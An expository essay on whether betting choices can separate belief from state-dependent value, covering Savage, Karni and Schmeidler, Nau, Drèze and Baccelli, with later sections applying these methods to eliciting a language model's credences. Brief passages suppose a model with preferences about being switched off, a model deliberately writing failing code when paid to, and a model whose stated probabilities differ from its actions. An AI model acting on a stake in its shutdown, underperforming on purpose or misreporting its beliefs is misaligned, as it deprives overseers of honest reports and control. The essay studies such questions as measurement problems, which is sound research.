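An observer learns even less when a bettor's choices do not depend on what she would receive if an event happened. She may give the event zero probability, which makes it cognitively null, or she may value every prize equally if it happens, which makes it conatively null. A prize in a given state adds its utility multiplied by the state's probability to the bet's expected utility. In both cases that product is the same for every prize, so an observer cannot tell from her choices which case holds.

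Savage's theory assumes that the probability of the man's victory is zero, but the election expert's bets are compatible with any credence in it below 1. She cannot be certain that he will win, because she would then have no reason to care what she receives if he loses, and she does care. Baccelli concludes that choices do not even settle which states a person regards as possible.

Savage could not simply forbid null events. His fifth postulate requires a person to prefer some prize to some other, because someone who is indifferent to everything reveals nothing. Extending this requirement to every event would require the expert to prefer a dollar to nothing even after the disaster, but it would prevent anyone from giving a probability of zero to a logically possible event. It would also contradict the rest of Savage's theory, which needs infinitely many states, each of them null. Similarly,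 a thrown dart must land somewhere, but the chance that it lands on any one exact point is zero.

### Aumann's letter and Savage's reply

Aumann put the case of Mr Smith to Savage in a letter dated 8 January 1971, which was published in 1987 in an appendix to an essay by the economist Jacques Drèze. According to Baccelli, Savage replied that the example misdescribes the prizes. Mr Smith, he said, is choosing among outcomes such as "50 dollars and the operation has failed" and "50 dollars and the operation has succeeded", rather than among sums of money, and nobody should be surprised that he values these outcomes differently.

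The reply has a good deal of force. Savage thought of a consequence as a "state of the person", and if the description of a prize already includes everything that matters to someone, nothing else can make it worth more in one state than in another. The violations of the third and fourth postulates also disappear, because 9 dollars now counts as a different prize for the cautious husband depending on his wife's fate, and each prize has its own utility.

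But Savage's theory requires a person to rank every act, meaning every assignment of prizes to states, and most of the new acts are impossible. One of them gives Mr Smith "50 dollars and the operation has succeeded" in the states in which the operation fails. With two outcomes of the operation and two sums of money, there are four redescribed prizes and 4 × 4 = 16 acts, of which only 4 are possible. With ten states, the share of possible acts falls to one in ten billion. The impossible acts include all those that give the same prize in every state, and Savage's theory uses these acts to determine what a prize is worth to someone. No experimenter can offer Mr Smith such an act, so he cannot show by his choices how he ranks it.

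Dropping the impossible acts does not help either. Each redescribed prize then occurs in only one state, so its utility can be adjusted to offset any change in that state's probability, as in the rescaling argument. *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* objects more broadly that the set of all acts must include "incoherent acts", which pair a state with a consequence that the state rules out. It considers three ways of dealing with these acts and finds that each limits what choice experiments can reveal about belief.

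Baccelli also objects that once the description of every prize includes its state, no conceivable behaviour would count as state-dependent utility, not even the ordinary cases that insurance economists study. Savage called his third and fourth conditions postulates because a person might violate them. The redescription removes these violations by changing what counts as a prize, so the theorist can no longer state the difference between a husband who would enjoy money less as a widower and one who would not.

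### Odds that never lose for certain

De Finetti had a separate argument for treating betting prices as probabilities. Suppose someone will pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if E is true, and 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if E is false. If a bookmaker sells her both, she spends 1.20 and gets back 1, so she loses 0.20 whatever happens. Prices are "coherent" if they can't lead to a sure loss like this, and de Finetti proved that prices are coherent exactly when they obey the laws of probability. This is called the Dutch book argument, and it is easily misread as showing that coherent prices are the bettor's degrees of belief.

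The uninsured woman from the previous section shows why this does not follow. With a credence of 0.2 and an r of 4, she prices a small ticket on E at 0.50. Her odds on not-E are 0.8 × 1 to 0.2 × 4, or 1 to 1, so she also prices a small ticket on not-E at 0.50. Because the two prices add up to 1, no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from her, even though neither price equals her credence. The same holds for any number of states if the bettor always prefers more money to less, because her risk-neutral probabilities are then never negative and always add up to 1.

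A bookmaker cannot guarantee himself a profit from the woman who bets in two currencies, even though her dollar prices and her yen prices imply different probabilities. Suppose he sells her a ticket that pays 100 yen in the first state for 40.54 yen, and buys from her a ticket that pays one dollar in the first state for a third of a dollar. The two tickets pay the same amount, so he is left with 40.54 yen minus a third of a dollar. A third of a dollar is worth 33.33 yen in the first state, so he gains about 7 yen. In the second state it is worth 41.67 yen and he loses about 1 yen, and in the third it is worth 50 yen and he loses about 9. He has made an ordinary bet on the exchange rate. Her dollar prices and yen prices are each coherent and are consistent with each other.

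Watching how a bettor responds to evidence does not separate her beliefs from her values either. Suppose she bets on E at even odds. Her credence may be 1/2 with r = 1, or 1/3 with r = 2, where r is the value of a dollar to her if E is true divided by its value if E is false. She then observes something twice as likely if E is true as if it is false. In the first case her credence odds double from 1 to 2. In the second they double from 1/2 to 1, and multiplying by r gives 2. She bets at 2 to 1 in both cases. Karni and Schmeidler give the general result that two different priors can lead by Bayes' rule to different posteriors that produce the same choices. Nau (2005), in *Bayesianism without priors, acts without consequences*, shows that betting prices for money follow Bayes' rule as long as the bettor has no stake in the experiment and, given whether the hypothesis is true, no influence over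 it. So a bettor may be coherent and update perfectly while her prices differ from her beliefs both before and after the evidence.

### Three replies

Many theorists answer that state-independent utility is a convention, like measuring temperature in Celsius rather than Fahrenheit. No choice a person makes depends on it, they argue, so they may as well adopt the simplest version and call the resulting number the person's probability. The economist Edi Karni, who criticizes the practice, accepts that it is a convention and stresses that it "lacks choice-behavioral implications" (quoted in Baccelli).

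Karni and Schmeidler use a convention of this sort to recover a result of Kenneth Arrow's. Arrow proved that a risk-averse person will put at least a little money into a risky asset if its expected return is higher than that of a safe one. Calculating an expected return requires probabilities, and under state-dependent utility many sets of probabilities fit the same choices. Karni and Schmeidler scale the utilities so that the first extra dollar is worth 1 in every state. The probabilities that go with this scale are the person's prices for small tickets, and Arrow's result holds when expected returns are calculated with them.

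They say explicitly that these numbers need not represent what the person believes. The numbers also change when she becomes richer or poorer. Karni and Schmeidler mention another scale, on which the worst prize has utility 0 and the best has utility 1 in every state. Applied to the cautious Mr Smith, with sums between 0 and 100 dollars, this scale gives his wife's death a probability of 1/11. The first scale gives it 5/6 if he has only one cent, and his actual credence is 1/2. An economist proving a theorem about investment can use whichever scale is convenient, but Mrs Smith needs to know his credence.

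The comparison with temperature scales therefore fails on the point that matters to her, because thermometers with different scales agree on which of two rooms is warmer, whereas two conventions about utility can disagree on which of two events a person thinks more likely. Baccelli argues that state-independent utility can't be defended as a slightly false assumption that makes the theory simpler, since rival assumptions fit the same choices equally well and so the data could not show it to be slightly false. Economists also do without it whenever they are not trying to measure belief.

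Nau gives up measuring belief separately from value. An observer can multiply each state's probability by the utility of each prize in that state, then add up the products for each act to predict which act a person will choose. The person's choices determine these products, except that the observer can multiply them all by one common factor or add a constant within each state without changing the predictions. This method works for the cautious and the ascetic husbands, whom Savage's theory could not accommodate, and it needs no impossible acts. In Nau's version, the observable measure of belief is the rate at which a person will bet money.

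Using only the product of credence and utility is hard to fault for forecasting someone's trades, and a bank that wants to know at what price a client will sell needs nothing else. It fails for the outsider who consulted the election expert, because he had no interest in her future bets. It can also fail at prediction when circumstances change only one of the two factors. Suppose a friend promises that if Mr Smith's wife dies, he will look after Mr Smith so well that he would enjoy money as much as before. The downhearted husband's price for a ticket on her death rises from 1/3 to 1/2. His double, whose credence was 1/3 and who would have enjoyed money just as much anyway, does not change his price, although their products were identical before the promise. Baccelli adds, citing Karni, that products can also mislead in some strategic situations that unfold over time.

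Nau holds that the same indeterminacy affects every theory of choice that starts from payoffs, including theories for people who do not maximize expected utility. Baccelli disagrees, arguing that under certain assumptions such people's choices reveal more. Roughly, someone who gives extra weight to the worse outcome must compare how well off he would be in different states to know which outcome is worse. The pattern of his choices changes at the point where he would be equally well off either way, and an observer can look for that point. An expected-utility maximizer makes no such comparison, so her choices don't reveal this point. If Baccelli is right, belief and value are therefore harder to separate for the ideally rational bettor of the standard theory.

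The remaining reply is to treat belief as a primitive, which a theory takes as given instead of defining it through choices. Statisticians and game theorists routinely do this when they start from a prior probability without asking which bets would reveal it. Another tradition starts from people's judgments that one event is more likely than another. Nau accepts that "true probability" makes sense only if belief is primitive, but he regards this as a reason to do without it, since the only evidence for it would be "unsubstantiated verbal reports".

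His complaint is partly fair. Suppose a bettor says that her credence in E is 0.9 but prices a small ticket on E at 0.10. These numbers are consistent if a dollar is worth 1/81 as much to her when E happens as when it doesn't (r = 1/81). Any reported credence and any price strictly between 0 and 1 can be reconciled this way, so bets alone can never expose a false report, whether it comes from an expert with something to hide or from a language model whose stated probabilities have nothing to do with its decisions. To doubt her, an observer needs independent reason to think that a dollar would not lose almost all its value to her if E happened.

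## Separating the two with lotteries over stated probabilities

An observer who knew what a dollar was worth to a bettor in each state could divide that value out of her bets to recover her credence. Around 1980, Karni and Schmeidler proposed measuring that value by asking her to rank imaginary gambles with stated probabilities for the states, so that she doesn't have to judge how likely the states are.

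Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, wanted a theory that would cover both crimes that may end in prison and insurance on things money can't replace, such as life, health and heirlooms. Kenneth Arrow had claimed that observation cannot separate a person's tastes from her beliefs in cases like these. Karni and Schmeidler replied that this depends on how much a theorist may reasonably assume about her behaviour.

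### Dividing one ranking by another

The method has three steps. Mr Smith begins by ranking ordinary bets, each of which gives him a lottery ticket in every state, for instance an even chance of 100 dollars if the operation succeeds and a sure 50 dollars if it fails. His ranking has to obey the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- He can compare any two bets, and his comparisons don't run in circles.
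- If he prefers one bet to another, he still does after someone mixes the same chance of a third bet into both. This is the independence axiom.
- No bet is so good or so bad that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else.

The ranking then fixes a number w(x, s) for each prize x in each state s, apart from a common scale and a constant within each state. This is the product of belief and value at which Nau is content to stop:

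w(x, s) = p(s) × u(x, s).

Next, Mr Smith ranks hypothetical lotteries over pairs of a prize and a state. One might give a 30 percent chance of "50 dollars and the operation has succeeded" and a 70 percent chance of "no money and the operation has failed". None of these lotteries is contradictory, unlike the impossible acts that followed from Savage's reply to Aumann, because a lottery only assigns a probability to each pair. If this second ranking satisfies the same axioms, it determines the utility u(x, s) independently of his credences.

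In the last step the observer divides w by u, which is valid only if both rankings come from the same tastes. Karni and Schmeidler guarantee this with a consistency condition. It applies to two hypothetical lotteries that give every state a positive probability and differ only in what Mr Smith receives if the operation fails. Each lottery becomes an ordinary bet when its prizes are kept and the stated probabilities of success and failure are dropped. Mr Smith must prefer the first lottery to the second exactly when he prefers the first bet to the second. The condition holds in both directions only for states in which prizes affect his ordinary choices. A later version, *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), states the condition more simply by requiring the two rankings to agree within each state.

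Two utility functions that rank the same lotteries in the same way can differ only in their scale and by a constant. So in each state

w(x, s) = c(s) × u(x, s) + d(s),

where c(s) is positive. The constant d(s) has no effect on any bet and can be dropped. The credence in a state is its scale factor divided by the sum of all the factors:

p(s) = c(s) / Σ c(t).

This works for three of the four husbands. In every case, u is x if the operation succeeds. The table gives the figures for when it fails, without the constants and scaled so that the factors add up to 1.

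| Mr Smith if she dies | w, from ordinary bets | u, from hypothetical lotteries | w divided by u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | ½√x | √x | 1/2 |
| Ascetic | −x/3 | −x | 1/3 |
| Downhearted | x/4 | x/2 | 1/2 |
| Devastated | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

The division recovers the right credence for the cautious and ascetic husbands, whose bets alone gave no usable answer. It also distinguishes the downhearted husband from his double. The double has the same w, x/4, but his u is x, so his unnormalized credences are 1/4 for death and 1/2 for survival. Scaling these to add up to 1 makes his credence in death 1/3.

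When the prize has linear value within each state, the observer needs only one price and one hypothetical question. Suppose an agent prices a small ticket on E at about 0.0588, which is odds of 1 to 16. The observer asks it to suppose that E and not-E have a probability of one half each, and finds that it is indifferent between 4 more units if E happens and 1 more unit if it does not. Then

½ × 4a₁ = ½ × 1a₀, so r = a₁/a₀ = 1/4.

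By the odds formula, the agent's credence odds are its betting odds divided by r, or (1/16) / (1/4) = 1/4, so p is 0.2. An observer who had only the price would have reported a credence of about 6 percent. The observer could have stated a probability other than one half and found the same r. With a stated probability of 0.1 for E, the agent would have been indifferent between 36 units if E happens and 1 unit if it does not, since 0.1 × 36 × 1/4 = 0.9 × 1, and r would again be 1/4.

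The consistency condition does not test the agent's comparison of 4 units in one state with 1 unit in the other, which is the answer that matters most here. The condition concerns only rankings within a single state, and an agent that values units linearly will prefer more to fewer in both states whatever its r is. If the agent had wrongly claimed to be indifferent between 2 units in the first state and 1 in the second, it would still have met the condition, and the observer would have inferred odds of 1 to 8, a credence of about 0.11.

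Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane prove a closely related theorem in the paper that contains the dollar and yen bets. In their version, an experiment with known odds, like the spin of a wheel, decides both which state occurs and which prize the bettor gets. If prizes matter to her in every state, and her ranking of these lotteries obeys the axioms and agrees with her ordinary bets within each state, only one probability distribution fits both the ranking and the bets.

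For the woman who bets in two currencies, rice is worth the same in every state, but a bag costs two dollars in the first state and one dollar in the others. Her bets on a wheel that gives each state a one-third chance would therefore show that a dollar is worth half as much to her in the first state as in the second or third. Her dollar bets on the states themselves weight the three equally. Dividing those weights by the dollar's relative values of 1/2, 1 and 1 gives 2 to 1 to 1, or credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Her yen bets weight the states 15 to 12 to 10, and a yen is worth 1/200, 1/125 and 1/150 of a bag of rice. Dividing gives 3000 to 1500 to 1500, which is also 2 to 1 to 1. The two experimenters now get the same credences without having to decide which currency has a stable value.

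### When nothing would matter after the event

The division fails for the devastated husband because both numbers are zero. He doesn't care what he would receive after his wife's death, so it affects neither his bets nor his answers about hypothetical lotteries. Karni and Schmeidler use a two-state example to show that, even when both rankings are known, the probability of such a state can be any number below 1.

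The hypothetical lotteries do at least tell the observer why the bets are uninformative. If a bettor ignores prizes on E in ordinary bets but cares about them when a lottery states that E has a fair chance, she must give E a probability of zero. If she ignores them in both, she would not care what she received. Baccelli uses this to define the difference between cognitively and conatively null events, which ordinary bets could not express. (The remaining combination, caring in ordinary bets but not in hypothetical ones, would break the consistency condition.)

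So the outsider who consulted the election expert could learn that her price of zero did not reflect her opinion about the election, but he still would not learn that her credence was 0.9. If two other candidates were also standing, and she cared about money whichever of them won, he could work out how likely she thought each was to win relative to the other.

A different problem arises when the bettor would care only a little about money after the event. Suppose the expert's credence is 0.9 and a dollar is worth a thousandth as much to her if the man wins. Her betting odds are 9 × 1/1000, which is a price of about 0.9 cents for a bet that pays a dollar. An observer who rounds this up to one cent infers a credence of 0.91, and one who rounds it down to nothing infers zero. An error in the r she reports also matters. If she reported 1/2000, he would infer about 0.95, and if she reported 1/500,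 about 0.82. The method works in principle for every r above zero, but in practice, when r is small, it needs a very precise measurement of the price.

### Whether these preferences are choices

Economists like to infer beliefs from choices, but it is doubtful that anyone could ever make some of the choices this method relies on. Baccelli sorts these choices by the probabilities stated in the two options. If both options state the bettor's actual credences, her ranking is an ordinary choice. If both state the same probabilities but these aren't hers, her ranking can be read as the choice she would make if those were her credences, as in the coin-toss example above.

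The difficulty arises when the stated probabilities differ between options. Mr Smith may prefer "100 dollars and the operation has succeeded" to "no money and the operation has failed", but his wife's survival is certain in the first option and her death is certain in the second. A person acts on the beliefs she has and cannot choose to act on a different set, so no behaviour, real or counterfactual, would count as making this choice. Baccelli calls such comparisons "impossible choices".

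Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, require only that a person's actual preferences be consistent with the preferences she would have under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states. Wakker (1987), in *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility*, says this recovers her probabilities uniquely. Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, disagree, because the result depends on an arbitrary choice of the hypothetical distribution. The two claims are compatible if the recovered probabilities are unique for a given hypothetical distribution but may change with the distribution.

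Preferences under a stated distribution are still products of belief and value, so the observer can divide out the belief only by assuming that the person adopts the stated probability. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.2 and an r of 1/4, like the agent above, but is averse to E and treats any stated odds on it as half what they are. When told that E has a probability of 1/2, she reasons as if the odds were 1 to 2, and values 8 units if E happens the same as 1 unit if it doesn't. The observer wrongly infers that r is 1/8 and that her credence is 1/3.

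Asking her again with other numbers won't expose the mistake, because she halves the odds each time and the observer gets 1/3 each time. Her rankings of lotteries that give E different probabilities can expose it, because someone who distorts the odds this way will violate the independence axiom somewhere in those rankings. These comparisons are therefore needed, even though they are the hardest to regard as choices. According to Baccelli, Karni and Mongin proved that preferences under a single stated distribution cannot uniquely identify a person's beliefs.

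Karni and Schmeidler anticipated this complaint and tried to make the comparisons seem less strange. A football fan, for example, has to choose between watching a match in an open stadium and watching it at home on television. Before hearing the forecast, he may decide to stay at home unless the chance of rain is below ten percent. This is an ordinary preference, although it depends on probabilities he does not yet hold. Karni and Schmeidler admit that it is harder to imagine choosing between the stadium in the rain and home in sunshine. But people do sometimes make choices that change the probabilities. A traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land changes the probabilities of how long she will live, and so reveals a preference between two lotteries that give the same state different chances.

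The traveller's example is convincing for events that a person can influence, but less so in the cases of Mr Smith, who can do nothing about the operation, and the expert, who cannot decide the election.

Karni and Schmeidler also point out that critics had attacked Savage's theory for requiring people to rank acts that nobody could offer them. Baccelli says that Karni and Mongin press this point by asking whether ordinary preferences are immune to the criticisms made of hypothetical ones. The question is fair because no experimenter observes more than a handful of the rankings that Savage requires. The standard theory therefore has no cleaner evidence for its probabilities, though this doesn't show that the hypothetical answers are accurate.

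Even when a person's bets look perfectly state-independent, as the downhearted husband's do, the probability found with hypothetical lotteries may differ from the one given by Anscombe and Aumann's standard theorem. Karni and Mongin claim that the probability found with the lotteries is the one that represents the person's beliefs. Mongin (2011) defends a broader version of this claim against a view he associates with the philosopher Donald Davidson, that decision theory improves on everyday talk of belief and desire but still cannot separate the two empirically.

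Baccelli raises the objection to show the method's drawback, which he thinks is unavoidable. Even those who dismiss the problem agree that bets cannot distinguish the downhearted husband from his double. Baccelli also describes a bettor whose utility for x dollars is x in one state, −x in another, √x in a third and −√x in the last. Her utilities in these states have so little in common that he knows of no theorem that could recover her probabilities from her choices alone. He concludes that if a person has no influence on an event, any complete way of identifying her belief about it must use preferences that go beyond choices.

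But if the hypothetical answers are not choices, they are reports, and Nau could ask why an observer who trusts them does not just ask the person for her credence. Baccelli answers that some of the evidence still comes from real choices, so the inferred belief is connected to what she is ready to act on. That connection is weak if she has a reason to mislead, because she can misstate what a dollar is worth to her as easily as she can misstate her credence.

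The lotteries are more useful for checking a credence that someone has already stated. The bettor who said 0.9 but priced her ticket at 0.10 was consistent only if her r was 1/81. An observer can ask her to suppose that E is as likely as not, and then ask whether she would need 81 dollars if E is true to match one dollar if E is false. If she would trade one dollar for one dollar, her stated credence, her price and her answer cannot all be right.

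### Stating a probability to a language model

A surgeon told to suppose that an operation has even odds can't forget what he knows about it. With a language model, an experimenter can write any probability into the prompt, then ask again with a different one in a fresh conversation, so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. But the model's choices may not depend on the stated probability in the way the experimenter assumes.

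The model may ignore the probability stated in the prompt and keep its own belief about E. Suppose the agent with a credence of 0.2, an r of 1/4 and a price of 0.0588 does this. Whatever the prompt states, it will be indifferent between 16 units if E happens and 1 unit if it does not, because 0.2 × 16 × 1/4 = 0.8. If the prompt states 0.5, the observer infers an r of 1/16 and a credence of 0.5. If the prompt states 0.1, he infers a credence of 0.1. The inferred credence always equals the stated probability, and an observer who uses only one stated probability could easily mistake it for the model's own credence.

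The remedy is to repeat the question with several stated probabilities. The table shows the credence an observer would infer for this agent, depending on how the agent treats the stated probability. "Meets it halfway" means the agent averages the stated log odds with its own.

| What the agent does | Prompt states 0.1 | Prompt states 0.2 | Prompt states 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts the stated probability | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
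| Meets it halfway | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Ignores it | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Counts units only | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

If the inferred credence rises with the stated probability, the model has not fully adopted the stated probability. If it has partly adopted it, the observer can look for the stated probability at which the method returns the same number, here 0.2. That number is the model's own credence, assuming the model gives the same relative weights to its own credence and the stated probability throughout. The method also fails to detect a model that, like the woman who flinches, shades every stated probability by a constant factor in the odds.

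In the last row, the model multiplies units by probabilities and picks the larger total, without considering what a unit would be worth to it if E happened. The observer then infers an r of 1 and a credence equal to the betting price. Repeating the question with new numbers doesn't help, because the answers are stable, and a model that really valued the prize equally in both states would give the same ones.

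Prizes of different kinds can separate these two models. The model in the earlier example would rather fund malaria nets than a software project when it is about to be switched off. The experimenter offers it hypothetical lotteries that differ only in what is donated if it is switched off, say 100 dollars for nets or 110 dollars for software. A model that is drawing on its own preferences should pick the nets, provided it also picks them at those amounts in ordinary bets. One that is only comparing dollar amounts will pick the software. This test applies Karni and Schmeidler's consistency condition, and it works here because the prizes differ in kind as well as amount.

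The model may also answer as a character. If asked to suppose that it faces an even chance of being switched off, it might say what an AI in a story would want, or what a typical person would say about dying. The experimenter can vary the parts of the prompt that suggest a role, such as the tone of the scenario or the name of the system, while keeping the prizes and probabilities fixed. If r changes with these details, it at least partly reflects the character. A stable r is weaker evidence that the answers reflect the model's own preferences, since the model could play the same character every time.

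For harmless events, the experimenter can do better by making the lottery real. Suppose E is the event that the model's next task is a translation rather than a piece of code. He can draw lots with the stated odds, assign the task accordingly and award the prize. If the model's r in these real draws matches its r in imagined ones, that is some reason to trust its answers about other imagined lotteries. The inference is weaker for events that no experimenter could stage, which are often the ones he most wants to ask about.

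A recent experiment built for another purpose supplies most of the design for testing whether models adopt stated probabilities. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, 2026) took 200 cases from 20 public datasets and asked six small open models how probable an outcome was, for example whether a certain student would drop out. They averaged five answers to get each model's reference belief. In a fresh conversation, they presented the same evidence along with a decision to make and the penalties for getting it wrong, and asked for both a probability and an action. Only the penalties and the wording changed, so they must have caused any systematic change in the probability.

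The costs determine the probability above which a model should act. If unnecessary support for the student costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, the threshold is 100/(100 + 1,000), or about 0.09. Before extra training, the small models often acted against the probabilities they had just stated, and those probabilities shifted once payoffs appeared. Training them on their own earlier estimates, each paired with the action it implied, made them substantially more coherent.

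Dividing w by u assumes that the same credence lies behind all the ordinary bets, so beliefs that shift with the stakes would invalidate the division even if the model adopted every stated probability. Some movement is only noise, because a model gives slightly different answers each time. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues therefore calculate how large the average shift would be from noise alone. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.1, for instance, the average shift would be almost 0.09 even if the model's belief had not moved. Comparisons of inferred credences across prompts need a similar allowance for noise.

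To test whether a model acts on a stipulated probability, an experimenter could state one that conflicts with the evidence. Suppose a model puts the student's chance of dropping out at 0.8 and the prompt then tells it to assume the chance is 0.3. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold for intervening is 0.5, so a model that adopts the stated figure will not intervene and one that keeps its own will. Asking the model to repeat the probability is not enough, because it could write 0.3 and still act on 0.8. Varying how bad each error is would show roughly which probability its actions reflect. Lotteries over coins or dice would be a poor substitute, because the model has no conflicting estimate to set aside.

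## Separating the two with influence, new evidence and proxy events

Hypothetical lotteries can separate belief from value, but only if the bettor answers truthfully about gambles that nobody could stage. Other theorists have kept to bets that an experimenter could offer and changed the circumstances around them. The bettor may be able to influence the event, bet again after seeing evidence about it, or bet on a connected event.

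### An archer who can miss on purpose

An archer about to compete at the Olympics has a real chance of winning. He is indifferent between a 100-dollar bet on his victory, one on his defeat and one on a coin landing heads. Drèze (1987), in *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, asks whether the archer must also be indifferent when the prize is 100,000 dollars. He need not be, for two unrelated reasons. First, his utility may be state-dependent, since winning might turn him from a contented gym teacher into a rich maker of sports goods who is much more willing to take financial risks. Second, a 100,000-dollar prize for losing might tempt him to miss. Decision theorists call this *moral hazard*, a term from insurance, where a policy worth more than the house can lead its owner to be careless or even to burn it down.

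Drèze proposes a test for whether someone can influence the outcome of a bet. A coin toss will decide whether the archer gets the 100,000 dollars for winning or for losing, and he chooses whether the toss happens before or after the contest. If he can't affect the result, he has no reason to care about the timing. If he insists on an early toss, he presumably plans to try to win or lose depending on how the coin lands. In Drèze's theory, a person may prefer the early toss but never the late one. Such a person behaves as if he had a set of probabilities to choose from and valued each bet by the one that makes it most attractive.

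When someone can influence the event he is betting on, an observer can also learn from whether he tries to bring it about. Suppose the archer wins with probability 0.5 if he tries and never wins if he doesn't. A dollar is worth twice as much to him if he wins as if he loses, so r is 2. He also values winning for its own sake, as much as an extra 1,000 dollars after losing. Suppose an observer who doesn't know r offers him a contract that pays x dollars if he wins and y dollars if he loses. He tries as long as 2x + 1,000 is greater than y. If x is 0, he starts missing on purpose when losing pays more than 1,000 dollars. If x is 500, he starts when it pays more than 2,000. The observer sees that it takes an extra 1,000 dollars for losing to offset an extra 500 for winning, and can infer that r is 2.

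The observer can tell from the archer's prices whether he intends to miss, without watching him shoot. Once he intends to miss, an extra dollar for winning is worthless to him, so his price for a small ticket on victory falls to zero. Until then he prices the ticket at 2/3, or odds of 2 to 1, and dividing those odds by r gives even odds, a credence of 0.5. Each time the archer chooses whether to try, he decides whether he would rather be a winner with x dollars or a loser with y, a choice that a bettor with no influence never has to make.

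It also follows that the archer has no double. A double would have the archer's chance of victory multiplied by some factor g₁ and his chance of defeat multiplied by g₀, with the utilities divided by the same factors. These factors can't change with the archer's aim if a dollar is worth the same to a champion whichever bet he took beforehand. The double's probabilities must also add up to 1 both when the archer tries and when he misses:

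0.5 × g₁ + 0.5 × g₀ = 1

0 × g₁ + 1 × g₀ = 1

The second equation makes g₀ equal to 1, and the first then makes g₁ equal to 1, so the double is the archer himself. Without the second equation, factors of 1.6 and 0.4 would also have worked.

Baccelli proves a general version. Call the list of an agent's chances for every state a probability vector. If the agent's ways of acting give at least as many linearly independent vectors as there are states, meaning that none of those vectors is a weighted combination of the others, only one set of beliefs fits the choices. He illustrates the condition with an agent who has three ways of acting and faces three states:

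| Way of acting | Too little influence | A rival that fits equally well | Enough influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Second | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 5/8, 1/8, 1/4 |
| Third | 1/12, 2/3, 1/4 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | 3/10, 1/10, 3/5 |

When the agent has too little influence, the second vector is the average of the other two, and the third state stays three times as likely as the first whatever the agent does. The rival assigns those two states equal probability and compensates by multiplying utilities by 1/2 in the first state and by 3/2 in the third. With enough influence, the agent can change the relative chances of all three states, and no rival fits its preferences.

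Baccelli's proof assumes that no way of acting makes a state impossible, that no way takes more effort than another, and that the value of a prize in a state does not depend on which bet the agent holds. Without the last assumption, he notes, the original problem returns for each bet separately. This could happen with the archer. A fixed dislike of missing on purpose would only move the point at which he switches. But suppose he felt that money earned by missing on purpose was tainted, and valued each such dollar at 80 cents. He would then start missing on purpose when y exceeded about 3.33x + 1,667. The observer would put r at 3.33 instead of 2, and the archer's credence at 0.375 instead of 0.5.

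Influence can also make an event look null when it isn't. *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) describes a manager who bets on promotions, including her own employee's, which she alone decides. She is offered two bets that both pay 100 dollars if he is not promoted. If he is promoted, one pays 50 dollars and the other pays nothing. She is indifferent between them because she plans not to promote him and to collect the 100 dollars. An observer who didn't know she was his manager might conclude that she thought his promotion impossible, although she can promote him whenever she likes.

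Baccelli argues that, contrary to claims by Drèze and Karni, influence is not enough in general to solve the problem of state-dependent utility. He also shows that the archer's choices match those of an optimist who has no influence and values every bet by the most favourable probability he considers possible. So an observer who recovers a set of probabilities from an agent's bets cannot tell whether the agent could bring them about or only considers them possible.

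Karni's own theories avoid that ambiguity by letting the observer see the actions as well as the bets. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* adds signals that arrive before the agent chooses an action and a bet. It also gives a practical reason for wanting the agent's true probabilities. An insurer who ascribes the wrong probabilities to a client may misjudge how new information will change the client's preferences. The insurer may then offer a revised policy that the client accepts but that gives the client the wrong incentives.

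A language model is in the archer's position when the event is one it really affects, such as whether its own code passes a test. An experimenter could offer it contracts on passing and failing, and look for the terms at which it starts to write code that fails. This takes a working test as well as a prompt. If the prompt merely describes some actions and states their chances, the model is choosing between hypothetical lotteries again. Training may also have left the model so disposed to do its tasks well that no prize would make it fail on purpose. The method does nothing for an election that the model can't sway, and for a harmful event it would mean handing the model influence just to find out what it believes. (A model that can affect its own shutdown has the influence already.)

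### Caution in place of influence

The argument about the archer's double relied on the fact that the probabilities behind his valuation change from one bet to another, not on his influence as such. Baccelli points out that these probabilities also change for many people who have no influence but depart from expected utility.

Suppose a woman finds any probability for E from 0.3 to 0.5 reasonable, and values each bet by whichever of these is worst for her, a rule economists call maxmin expected utility. Suppose also that a dollar is worth a fraction r as much to her if E happens as if it doesn't, and that r is 1/4. When her bets leave her worse off if E happens, she uses 0.5, and her price for a small ticket on E is 0.2. When they leave her better off if E happens, she uses 0.3, and her price is about 0.10. The price drops at the point where she would be equally well off either way, which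 is where she would have four times as much money if E happens as if it doesn't. An observer who finds that point can infer that r is 1/4, and so recover the range from 0.3 to 0.5. If she also minds E for its own sake, the drop comes at a different point. But she still needs four extra dollars if E happens to match each extra dollar if it doesn't, so an observer can work out r from two such points.

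Baccelli's cautious bettors cannot influence the states, yet under the same assumptions as before their choices identify their beliefs. This contradicts an established view, found in Drèze and Rustichini's survey *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, that belief and state-dependent utility can be told apart only as far as the agent can influence the states. A 2023 paper by Lasse Mononen on ambiguity, meaning uncertainty without settled probabilities, shows that utilities and probabilities are both fully identified if the uncertainty is full-dimensional. Roughly, the agent must be unsure of the relative chances of every pair of states, which resembles Baccelli's condition. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas 2025) lists Mononen's paper among the successes outside expected utility, and cites a 2020 paper by Karni for cases in which the problem persists.

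It is less clear that the recovered range is a belief. The woman may find any probability from 0.3 to 0.5 reasonable, or she may think that E has a probability of 0.4 but be wary of her own estimate. Baccelli concedes that sets of probabilities inferred from choices seem to mix belief with attitudes such as aversion to uncertainty. *A Non-Bayesian Theory of State-Dependent Utility* (Hill, 2019) proposes a model meant to separate imprecise beliefs from tastes, which may also be imprecise and vary with the state.

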